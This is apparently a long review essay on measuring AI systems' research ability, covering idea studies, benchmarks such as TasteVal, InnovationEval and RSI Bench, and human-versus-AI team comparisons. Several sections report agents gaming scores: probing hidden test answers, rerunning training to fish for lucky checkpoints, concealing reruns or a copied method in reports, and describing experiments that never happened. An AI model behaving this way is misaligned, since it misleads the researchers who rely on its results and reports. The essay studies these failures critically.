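In a follow-up experiment, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic they had chosen, with 19 ideas from people and 24 from AI. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

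| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects this could be luck. The human lead is significant on everything except novelty if the 181 reviews are treated as independent, but they aren't, because each project had four or five reviews. So the experiment gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

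Part of the drop came from changes during execution. Six of the AI ideas required human evaluation, which cost too much, so the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Without those six, ratings of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than ratings of the human ones.

A more important reason is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. A proposal's score therefore partly reflects how good the idea would be if it worked, and the 2024 model was better at making ideas sound good than at producing ones that worked.

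No one appears to have repeated this experiment with a current model. The experiment covered only prompting methods. Researchers normally revise their ideas after seeing the first results, but neither the people nor the AI could do so here.

### Current models as judges of proposals

In 2024, AI could not recognise good proposals well enough to generate thousands and keep the best. The best model judge that Si and colleagues tested agreed with the reviewers' rankings 53.3% of the time. The ideas Si chose by hand from the agent's output had an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the agent's own choices.

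Models have probably become better at judging ideas since then, but they are still behind people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark kept only the judgements they were strongly confident in. On the resulting 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement between humans. With so few pairs, the figure for Fable 5 could be off by about 10 percentage points.

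*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of 1,099 proposals, rebuilt from conference submissions, had sound methods. The models were strongly biased towards approval, according to a summary in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026). This bias makes their judgments little help in deciding which proposals to run.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares whole collections of ideas instead of single proposals. Six recent models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research. The proposals were far less similar to the work that human researchers later published than other human work was, and generating up to 17 times as many did not close the gap. This shows that the models' choice of ideas differs from people's, but not that it is worse, because a good idea that nobody else had would count against the models.

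### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results instead of opinions to judge research ideas. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Their system was a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs and a tool for finding related papers.

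They compared the system with 25 NLP researchers on 45 pairs. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, and the majority's answer was right for 22 of the 45 (48.9%). The system was right for 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair margin is small, and either percentage could be off by about 14 points. On all 1,585 test pairs, the system scored 77%, but the researchers did not attempt those.

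Models without the extra training did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about the same or slightly better. These scores are not directly comparable with the researchers', because the models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct winner both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25% rather than 50%.

Published papers leave out many failures, so predicting the results of unpublished work is a more realistic test. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons from the execution experiment, each between a new idea and an existing method. The system predicted 21 correctly (63.6%), which is encouraging but doesn't rule out chance.

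*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a similar test with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training, while a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% after training on past results. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, GPT-5 and the best small models all scored between 45% and 50%. So models can learn to predict results from the published record, but the skill carries over only partly to unfamiliar subjects.

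### The next step in a real project

In ordinary research, most choices are about what to do next rather than which project to start. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic studied these next-step choices in its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. The researchers were working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing.

Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

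Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this result does not mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of comparisons on detours and 20% on strong moves, about two-thirds of the researchers' choices would have to be detours for it to win half of all comparisons.

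Using Claude to judge Claude is another problem. The judge may prefer suggestions that resemble its own, or overlook the same things the other models overlook. The 20% result shows that it doesn't always favor Claude, but a weaker bias could still raise both win rates. Kanke found that when AI agents ranked their own proposed experiments, judges from the same company agreed with their rankings more than judges from other companies did.

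The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but had to guess how the model's step would have turned out. When the researcher's step was a detour, almost any sensible alternative might look better. Continuing the project both ways from the same point would give the judge two results to compare.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone because both models were tested on the same moments. But part of the improvement could come from newer models writing suggestions that the judge finds more persuasive.

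### Why good predictions are not enough

Judging a proposal, predicting a result and deciding what to run are different skills. Suppose a researcher has 40 chip-hours left and wants to make training faster. One experiment would use all 40 and has an 80% chance of finding a 2% improvement. Four others would each use 10 chip-hours and have a 25% chance of finding a 5% improvement. The researcher can use only one of the improvements.

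The large experiment is the most likely to succeed, but its expected improvement is only 1.6%. If the four small ones succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and the expected improvement is 3.4%. Someone could predict every probability correctly and still use the budget poorly by running the experiment most likely to succeed.

If all four small experiments rely on the same assumption, so that they all work or all fail, their expected improvement falls to 1.25% and the large experiment becomes the better choice. A good choice therefore depends on the cost of each experiment, the size of the possible gain and how much the experiments' assumptions overlap.

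AI's ideas are especially prone to overlap. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic were distinct. The models in Kanke's study also tended to converge. For one paper, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams.

Kanke gave six models seven recent NLP papers. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. The predictions were better than using the average success rate, but the rankings were less useful. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of the five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the model had proposed first worked about as well.

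This suggests that a model can predict results fairly well without being good at choosing experiments, though it isn't a strict test. AI judges decided which experiments were valuable, and there were no human researchers for comparison. The models also had information that every experiment would run, which reduced the incentive to rank them carefully.

### Choosing experiments under a budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, with 40 hours on a single H100 chip for each attempt. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so that differences in results would depend on these decisions. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

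The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (compute the expert needs to reach a score) / (compute the model needs to reach it)

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

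The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts showed no clear acceleration. Models have therefore improved recently mostly by reaching good results with less compute, rather than by reaching much better results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these attempts. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that each score would match the previous one and the lowest error that random variation allows. Predictions have improved fairly steadily since 2023, while the compute multiplier has accelerated sharply, which is another sign that the multiplier measures a different skill.

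The experts were still better at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

The models also seemed to do better when they knew how they would be scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance. The experts did not attempt the problems with the scoring method hidden, and their scores might have fallen too.

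The benchmark also did not require much originality. None of the experts' solutions, and none of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, contained a component new to the research literature. Most solutions from the experts and from the better AI attempts combined known methods.

### A test that includes the choice of problem

TasteVal measures how well a model uses compute on a problem someone else chose. Kanke notes that in early 2026, METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. By late November, agents at Google DeepMind controlled part of the compute used to develop Gemini, so a test of how well models choose which problems get compute would now be useful in practice.

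Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, letting it change its plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget. One way to do this would be:

1. Give the AI and a group of experts the same field, such as making language models cheaper to train, but no particular problem. Each side lists 20 experiments and estimates what they will cost.
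2. Give each side enough compute for about five of its experiments. It decides what to run, in what order and when to stop, and can change its choices after each result.
3. Have the same coding agent carry out the experiments for both sides.
4. Run the remaining experiments afterwards, and test every promising method again in a larger model.

The last step would distinguish poor ideas from poor choices among them. If the best five experiments on the AI's list would have saved 10% of training compute, and the five it chose saved 6%, it captured 60% of the possible saving. If it captured 95% but the best possible saving was only 1%, it chose well from a poor list. The experts and the AI could also choose from each other's lists, to show which is better at choosing from the same options.

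This would cost far more than asking people to score proposals, because most of the compute would go to experiments that neither side wanted to run. It would also favour ideas that show benefits quickly and in small models.

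## Whole projects designed by AI, scored against human results

In a whole research project, AI must come up with ideas, test them, interpret the results and produce a finished result. Four studies from 2026 gave agents projects of this kind in AI research. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that Anthropic's agents had far outscored two researchers on a problem with a numerical score. Owen and Bye found in October that agents achieved only a small part of the gain from a recent human-designed training method. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected the agents' results. In December, *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai) presented 45 shorter tasks from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The best model got less than a third of the way to a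 perfect score.

| Source | Project | Resources | What full marks mean | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues | Train a strong model using a weak model's labels | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | As good as training on correct labels | 97% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a post-training method | 3,000 chip-hours per agent | The gain from a published human method | 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
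| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an unpublished paper's question | Six days, $3,000 of model use, plus chips | A "strong accept" from the paper's authors | 2 out of 6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Yi and Gosai | Improve a working baseline on 45 tasks | Up to 12 chip-hours per task | The best score possible in theory | 29.7% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the oldest of these models and has the highest score, so better models can't explain the differences in scores. The differences come mostly from how clearly each test defined success, how new the answer had to be and how much of the work people had done before the agents started.

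### A score for every attempt

In *Automated alignment researchers*, Anthropic's agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model stands in for future models that may be much smarter than people.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the teacher labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, and made mistakes. The agents looked for ways to train the student on these labels without passing on the mistakes. A program scored each attempt:

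performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the student to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days. Each worked in an isolated computing environment, but they posted findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23.

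One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93, used information already in the student. Without using labels, the agent searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated better replies from worse ones. It then trained the student mainly on the examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. Finally, it adjusted the student to give the same answer regardless of the order of the two replies.

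At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours in the week, about a seventh of the agents' 800. They also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with working code for the old ones. The comparison therefore shows that the agents' methods beat older methods that the researchers had tuned for a week. Two researchers who had spent 800 hours on their own ideas might have done much better than 0.23.

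The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, and some of them exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out the correct answers to the five test questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and seeing which version scored higher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

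Five leaked answers would hardly affect the score on a large test, but picking the luckiest of many runs can inflate it considerably. Results on other data are therefore more informative. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data with only its settings changed, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

The methods have not yet proved useful in a production model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system to try one that had earlier recovered 0.78 of the gap. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method depends on Sonnet's own judgements, which they suspect they extracted poorly, and they tried only one way of extracting them. A single attempt with a method that wasn't the agents' best is weak evidence that such methods fail at full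 scale.

### New methods and remembered ones

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also has a numerical score, but the agents had to match the gain from a method that other researchers had already shown to work. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

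Only Sol made any progress. By a generous assessment, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. If a method takes twice as long per step, the baseline could train for twice as many steps in the same time on the same chips, so comparing them at equal steps favors the slower method. At similar training times, the part of Sol's gain that came from its method was 15% of SDPO's gain. Even this part seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

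Owen and Bye compared the agents with a successful published paper, not with people starting the same task, so the 15% doesn't measure how agents compare with a typical researcher. Many research projects fail, and a group of experts told to invent a new training method with 3,000 chip-hours might not have matched SDPO either. The 15% figure also depends on a single paper.

Fable 5's failure is particularly hard to interpret because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may have hurt its performance in InnovationEval, although it produced the best run in Prime Intellect's August speedrun experiment.

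Some evidence suggests that newer models can do more than tune existing methods when feedback is quick. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas. An attempt in this contest takes far less compute than testing a new post-training method for a language model, so an agent can fail many more times.

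Newer models are harder to test because the answer may have been in their training data, a problem called contamination. By the time Owen and Bye finished their report, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and the training data for both probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its own report, but it had searched for the name in the code it started with. From the scores alone, Astra would have seemed better at inventing methods.

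The agents had trouble carrying out ideas they remembered or were given, as well as inventing new ones. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results, and Fable 5 fell short of the original paper's results even when it had the full text.

A test like InnovationEval needs a new paper for each generation of models. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers because they avoid this problem for a while.

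### Questions without a score

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One is about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other is about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Those researchers wrote a research question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

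The persona paper got 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the detector paper got 1 ("strong reject"). The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents discarded these ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data.

A small test can make a good idea look useless. Suppose a signal gives the right answer 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A test on 50 examples would fail to reach statistical significance about three times out of four, while a test on 1,000 would almost always reach it. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, so a series of small tests left it with its least interesting one.

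Both agents stopped exploring early in the six days. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no such detector could exist. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example", since the agent had tested a few signals and concluded that none would work. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

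An AI reviewer read draft after draft of the agents' papers and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found most serious, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. AI reviews might be useful for training better research agents if they can reliably tell good research from bad. We can't tell from this case whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

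The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with rented chips and produced complete papers. In a survey beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from the journal Nature, includes the criticism that the software around the model had too few guard rails, so a better set-up might have helped. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a more realistic dataset but used up its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution. This makes it less likely that a fault in the original software caused the first failure, although the team spent less time refining the second set-up.

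The grading could also be biased. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own answers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose that this may have influenced the study's design and interpretation. However, at least one fault was not a matter of opinion, since both papers broke NeurIPS's nine-page limit and the conference would have rejected them without a review.

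Blind peer review would keep reviewers from knowing that AI wrote a paper, but their decisions are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, entered three AI-written papers in a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. It is hard to judge how impressive such a result is without knowing how many papers the system wrote and discarded beforehand.

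### What a perfect score means

RSI Bench avoids subjective grading and doesn't require agents to rediscover anything. Each task starts with a working baseline, and the agent tries to improve it before a hidden test. The tasks cover ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data, designing models and making inference cheaper. The score is the share of the remaining gap that the agent closes:

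score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

In Yi and Gosai's example, a baseline solves 11% of problems and an agent solves 74%. The agent closes 71% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 100%.

The benchmark has no human results, so this score can't be compared with what people achieve. The agent would have closed 129% of the gap to the best human solution to that task if that solution solved 60% of the problems, but 75% if it solved 95%. The average of 29.7% could likewise be better or worse than an expert would manage in the same time. *MLRC-Bench*, an earlier benchmark of seven research competitions, used the best human entries as its upper limit. Its best agent closed 9.3% of the gap, but this can't be compared directly with 29.7% because the upper limits differ.

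The choice of upper limit may also explain part of the low result on pre-training, where no model averaged more than 6.2%. For some tasks in the benchmark, a perfect score means zero loss. Text is never fully predictable, so some loss remains however good the model is. Suppose a pre-training task begins at a loss of 3.5, of which 1.75 can't be removed. An agent that reduces the loss to 3.3 closes 5.7% of the gap to zero, but it has eliminated 11.4% of the removable loss. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that the theoretical best isn't always achievable.

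Some of the agents' weakness is probably real, because they also stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. But a company deciding whether to hand over pre-training research to them would need to know what experts achieve on the same tasks.

RSI Bench averages each model's three attempts at every task, which lowers its score relative to the other studies. If an agent closed 60% of the gap twice and then fell below the baseline by 30% of the gap, it would score 30, even though a researcher could keep one of the good attempts. Anthropic's 97% and InnovationEval's 15% are best results, so they don't show how often an agent would do that well.

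The tasks are also small, using at most 12 hours on one H100 chip or the equivalent. OpenRSI, an early-stage project, plans tasks that use roughly 5,800 to 20,900 H100-hours per run and compare agents' results with those of the human recipe they start from. At $2 per chip-hour, the largest would cost about $42,000 per attempt, so repeating it enough times to rule out luck would be expensive.

RSI Bench has no human scores, so it is more useful for comparing models with one another. It uses the same tasks and upper limits for every model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about a month apart, and they scored 24.9% and 29.7% respectively.

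### How much people had already decided

People gave Anthropic's agents the problem, the data, the scoring program and code for existing methods. In the main runs, they also gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely described direction to explore. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested how much the directions mattered by running nine agents without them. Those agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers, and they improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

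Writing vague directions probably takes a researcher very little time. People would therefore get almost no credit for these runs under a measure based on working hours, even though the agents did clearly worse without their help.

More detailed plans were less useful. In preliminary runs, agents made much worse progress with a large set of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance than with vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work, and agents wasted compute pursuing them. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps also hurt progress, because agents started full training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea with little compute.

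This seems to conflict with the call for more guard rails in the shadow evaluations. One possible reason is that Anthropic's agents had a score, so they could see when an idea had failed. Without a score, an agent may need rules to stop it from settling on an answer too early. But Kirgis and colleagues set such rules, including a 48-hour minimum for exploration that a second agent could waive. Their agents ignored some of the rules as the project went on and still settled on an answer too early.

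Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, where the best model beat the experts, is one of the more fully specified tests. People chose the problem, and a separate agent wrote all the code.

When a company describes its own autonomous project, it can be hard to tell how much people specified. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, in response to a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol identified the training settings, chose the chips and ran the post-training script. Having a model choose settings for an existing script and run it can save researchers weeks, but this work requires much less originality than inventing a training method.

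Agents can also choose the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), they did so for five papers, which two AI models then reviewed. Gemini 4 Argon gave the papers an average of 5.4 out of 10 and rated them all good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1 and rated a paper definitely good enough in only 3 of its 10 reviews. Both gave higher marks for correctness than for novelty. According to 19 of the 20 reviews, a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design.

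These scores are weak evidence of quality because they come from AI reviewers that disagree with each other. They also combine the ability to choose a good question with the ability to investigate it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that when an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may result from a poor idea, poor execution or both. Giving people and agents the same question removes this ambiguity, but it also leaves out choosing the question, which is the part of research that people have so far handed over to AI least.

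### Misreported results

In InnovationEval, both models reported gains that their methods had not produced. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own.

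Picking the best of many runs can create a large apparent gain even when a method has no effect. Suppose scores from identical runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 100 will be about 2.5 points above it. Rerunning the chosen method with new seeds would expose the problem, because the gain would disappear. The image-classifier contest guards against this well by scoring each solution over 200 runs. With the same variation between runs, the average of 200 would usually be within about 0.14 points of the true value.

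False reports are also common outside AI research. *Into the Unknown* gave nine agents open questions from US national laboratories. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) reports that none of the 135 submissions met all the experts' requirements and that 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents described experiments that never took place. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine.

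In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no significant attempt to make the results look better than they were. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented a result in five cases, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five. These instructions may explain part of the difference from InnovationEval. The agents' goals may also have contributed, since those in InnovationEval were trying to raise a score, while those in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy a reviewer. Two projects are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

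RSI Bench relies less on agents' honesty. Before accepting a task, Scale has agents try to break the scoring program and fixes any weakness they find. It scores each submission in a clean environment, using a test the agent hasn't seen. A model also reads the record of each trial to look for rule-breaking. These precautions work for results that a program can measure, but they don't show whether a written explanation is right or an idea is new.

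Failures can also go unreported when people choose what to publish. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes and therefore hard to generalise from. A fairer record would list every project a company gave to its agents, including those it abandoned.

The effort needed to check results depends on the project. Owen and Bye had to examine every result by hand, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They had a numerical score to start from, and the methods used familiar concepts. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, because agents may then find methods that work but people can't understand.

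## Controlled comparisons of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams

The second metric on the list by Chan and colleagues compares AI alone, humans alone and mixed teams on the same tasks under matched limits. If AI alone did best, Chan and colleagues would take that as a sign that a company could automate more of its research. Anthropic's agents outscored two researchers on weak-to-strong supervision, but the agents and researchers did not work under equal conditions.

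The best-known experiments compare only two of the three kinds of team. AI working alone now usually matches or beats skilled people working without AI on coding and optimisation tasks with a clear score. It is harder to measure how much AI speeds up experienced people, partly because many of them no longer want to work without AI.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a company wants to know whether its researchers still add anything when an agent can speed up training code by itself. A fair test could work like this:

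1. Every arm gets the same tasks, with the same starting code, data and chips.
2. A lottery decides which researcher does which task, and whether with AI or without. If researchers could choose, they might save AI for the tasks that suit it. Nobody does the same task twice, because the second attempt would benefit from the first.
3. Every attempt has the same limit on time or cost.
4. The experimenters write an interaction protocol in advance, with rules for what humans and AI may do for each other in the mixed teams.
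5. Whoever scores the results does not know which arm produced them.

The third step is complicated because equal time and equal cost can be very different limits. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of choosing experiments under a budget, an expert's attempt cost about 32 times as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5. Equal time would give each side one attempt, while equal cost would give the model about 32 attempts, from which it could keep the best.

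Mixed teams are even harder to compare fairly. A team that gets a researcher for eight hours and an agent for eight hours has more resources than either the human-only or the AI-only team, and might win for that reason alone. Cutting the researcher's hours to cover the cost of the agent would barely reduce this advantage, because the agent costs so little. A more demanding test would let the AI-only team spend the equivalent of the researcher's pay on more attempts.

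The interaction protocol affects what we can conclude if the mixed teams perform best. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might review the AI's work, redirect it, supply background knowledge or take over part of a task. If people only review the AI's work and the mixed teams still perform best, human oversight is improving the results. The same result isn't evidence about oversight if the person and the AI work on separate parts and never look at each other's work.

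A strict protocol can also handicap the mixed teams, for example by making a researcher approve every step of an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Letting people use AI however they like is closer to normal work, but it may be hard to tell what the people contributed.

### When AI helps people but people hold it back

Suppose the humans score 50 on average, AI alone scores 60 and the mixed teams score 55. AI has raised the humans' score by 5 points, but the humans have lowered the AI's score by 5. A company that ran only the human-only and mixed arms would conclude that AI makes its researchers better, while one that ran only the AI-only and mixed arms would conclude that its researchers lower the AI's performance.

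If an agent alone averages 60 and a researcher alone averages 50, a mixed team would average 55 if each produced a solution and the researcher picked one by tossing a coin. The team can beat 60 only if the researcher and the agent are good at different tasks and somebody can tell which solution is better. For example, the agent might score 80 on half the tasks and 40 on the rest, while the researcher scores 40 and 60. Their averages are still 60 and 50, but a team that always picked the better solution would score 70.

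Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI's advice.

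Those experiments are out of date as evidence about AI research. They came out between 2020 and 2023, and in many of them a person made a decision after seeing a program's suggestion, which is very different from spending days with an agent that writes and runs its own code. Mixed teams did better on tasks that involved creating something than on decisions, and research includes a good deal of both.

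Mixed teams might still have an advantage in research if people are better at judging results, as the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test were. Comparing AI-only, human-only and mixed teams could show whether people's judgment is worth the time it takes.

A company that got scores of 50, 60 and 55 should still be careful about removing its researchers, because a score covers only what the scoring program or the graders check. If an agent's code contains a flaw that the test doesn't catch, a researcher who spends two hours finding it will lower the team's score but improve the product. Chan and colleagues therefore treat a lead for mixed teams as evidence that oversight is needed, but the absence of a lead is much weaker evidence that it isn't needed.

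### People and AI working separately

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, is the best-known early comparison of AI alone with people alone in AI research. It sets open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster on a chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* says that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high with 32 hours.

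AI scored four times as high as people in the two-hour version, but people did better in the 32-hour version, so a company that ran only one of them would have reached a different conclusion about whether AI could replace its researchers depending on which it chose. The AI of 2024 made progress quickly but gained little from more time, while people needed some of the first two hours to understand the problem. The fourfold ratio may exaggerate the early gap, since a person who has barely improved on the starting code has a score close to zero. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, so the results do not show how either side would have done on one uninterrupted project of that length.

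Models have since become much better at long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of public models on new and harder tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, the models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

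So a longer time limit no longer favours people as clearly as it did in 2024, at least where a program can score the result. (The 27 hours are not comparable with the 87 hours converted from Mythos Preview's index score.)

A time horizon is a kind of two-arm comparison between AI and people, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people took. The result therefore depends on who those people were. In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) explains that METR uses experts in the right field who have never seen the particular task, and compares them to a skilled engineer in the first days of a new job. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish much faster, which would make AI look less impressive.

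Estimates of how long a task takes people also depend on how the analyst treats those who fail. Suppose four people attempt a task, two finish in 10 hours and the other two give up after 20. METR's original method averages only the successful attempts and records a 10-hour task, although many skilled people would need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took the failed attempts into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon would be about 12 or 62 hours.

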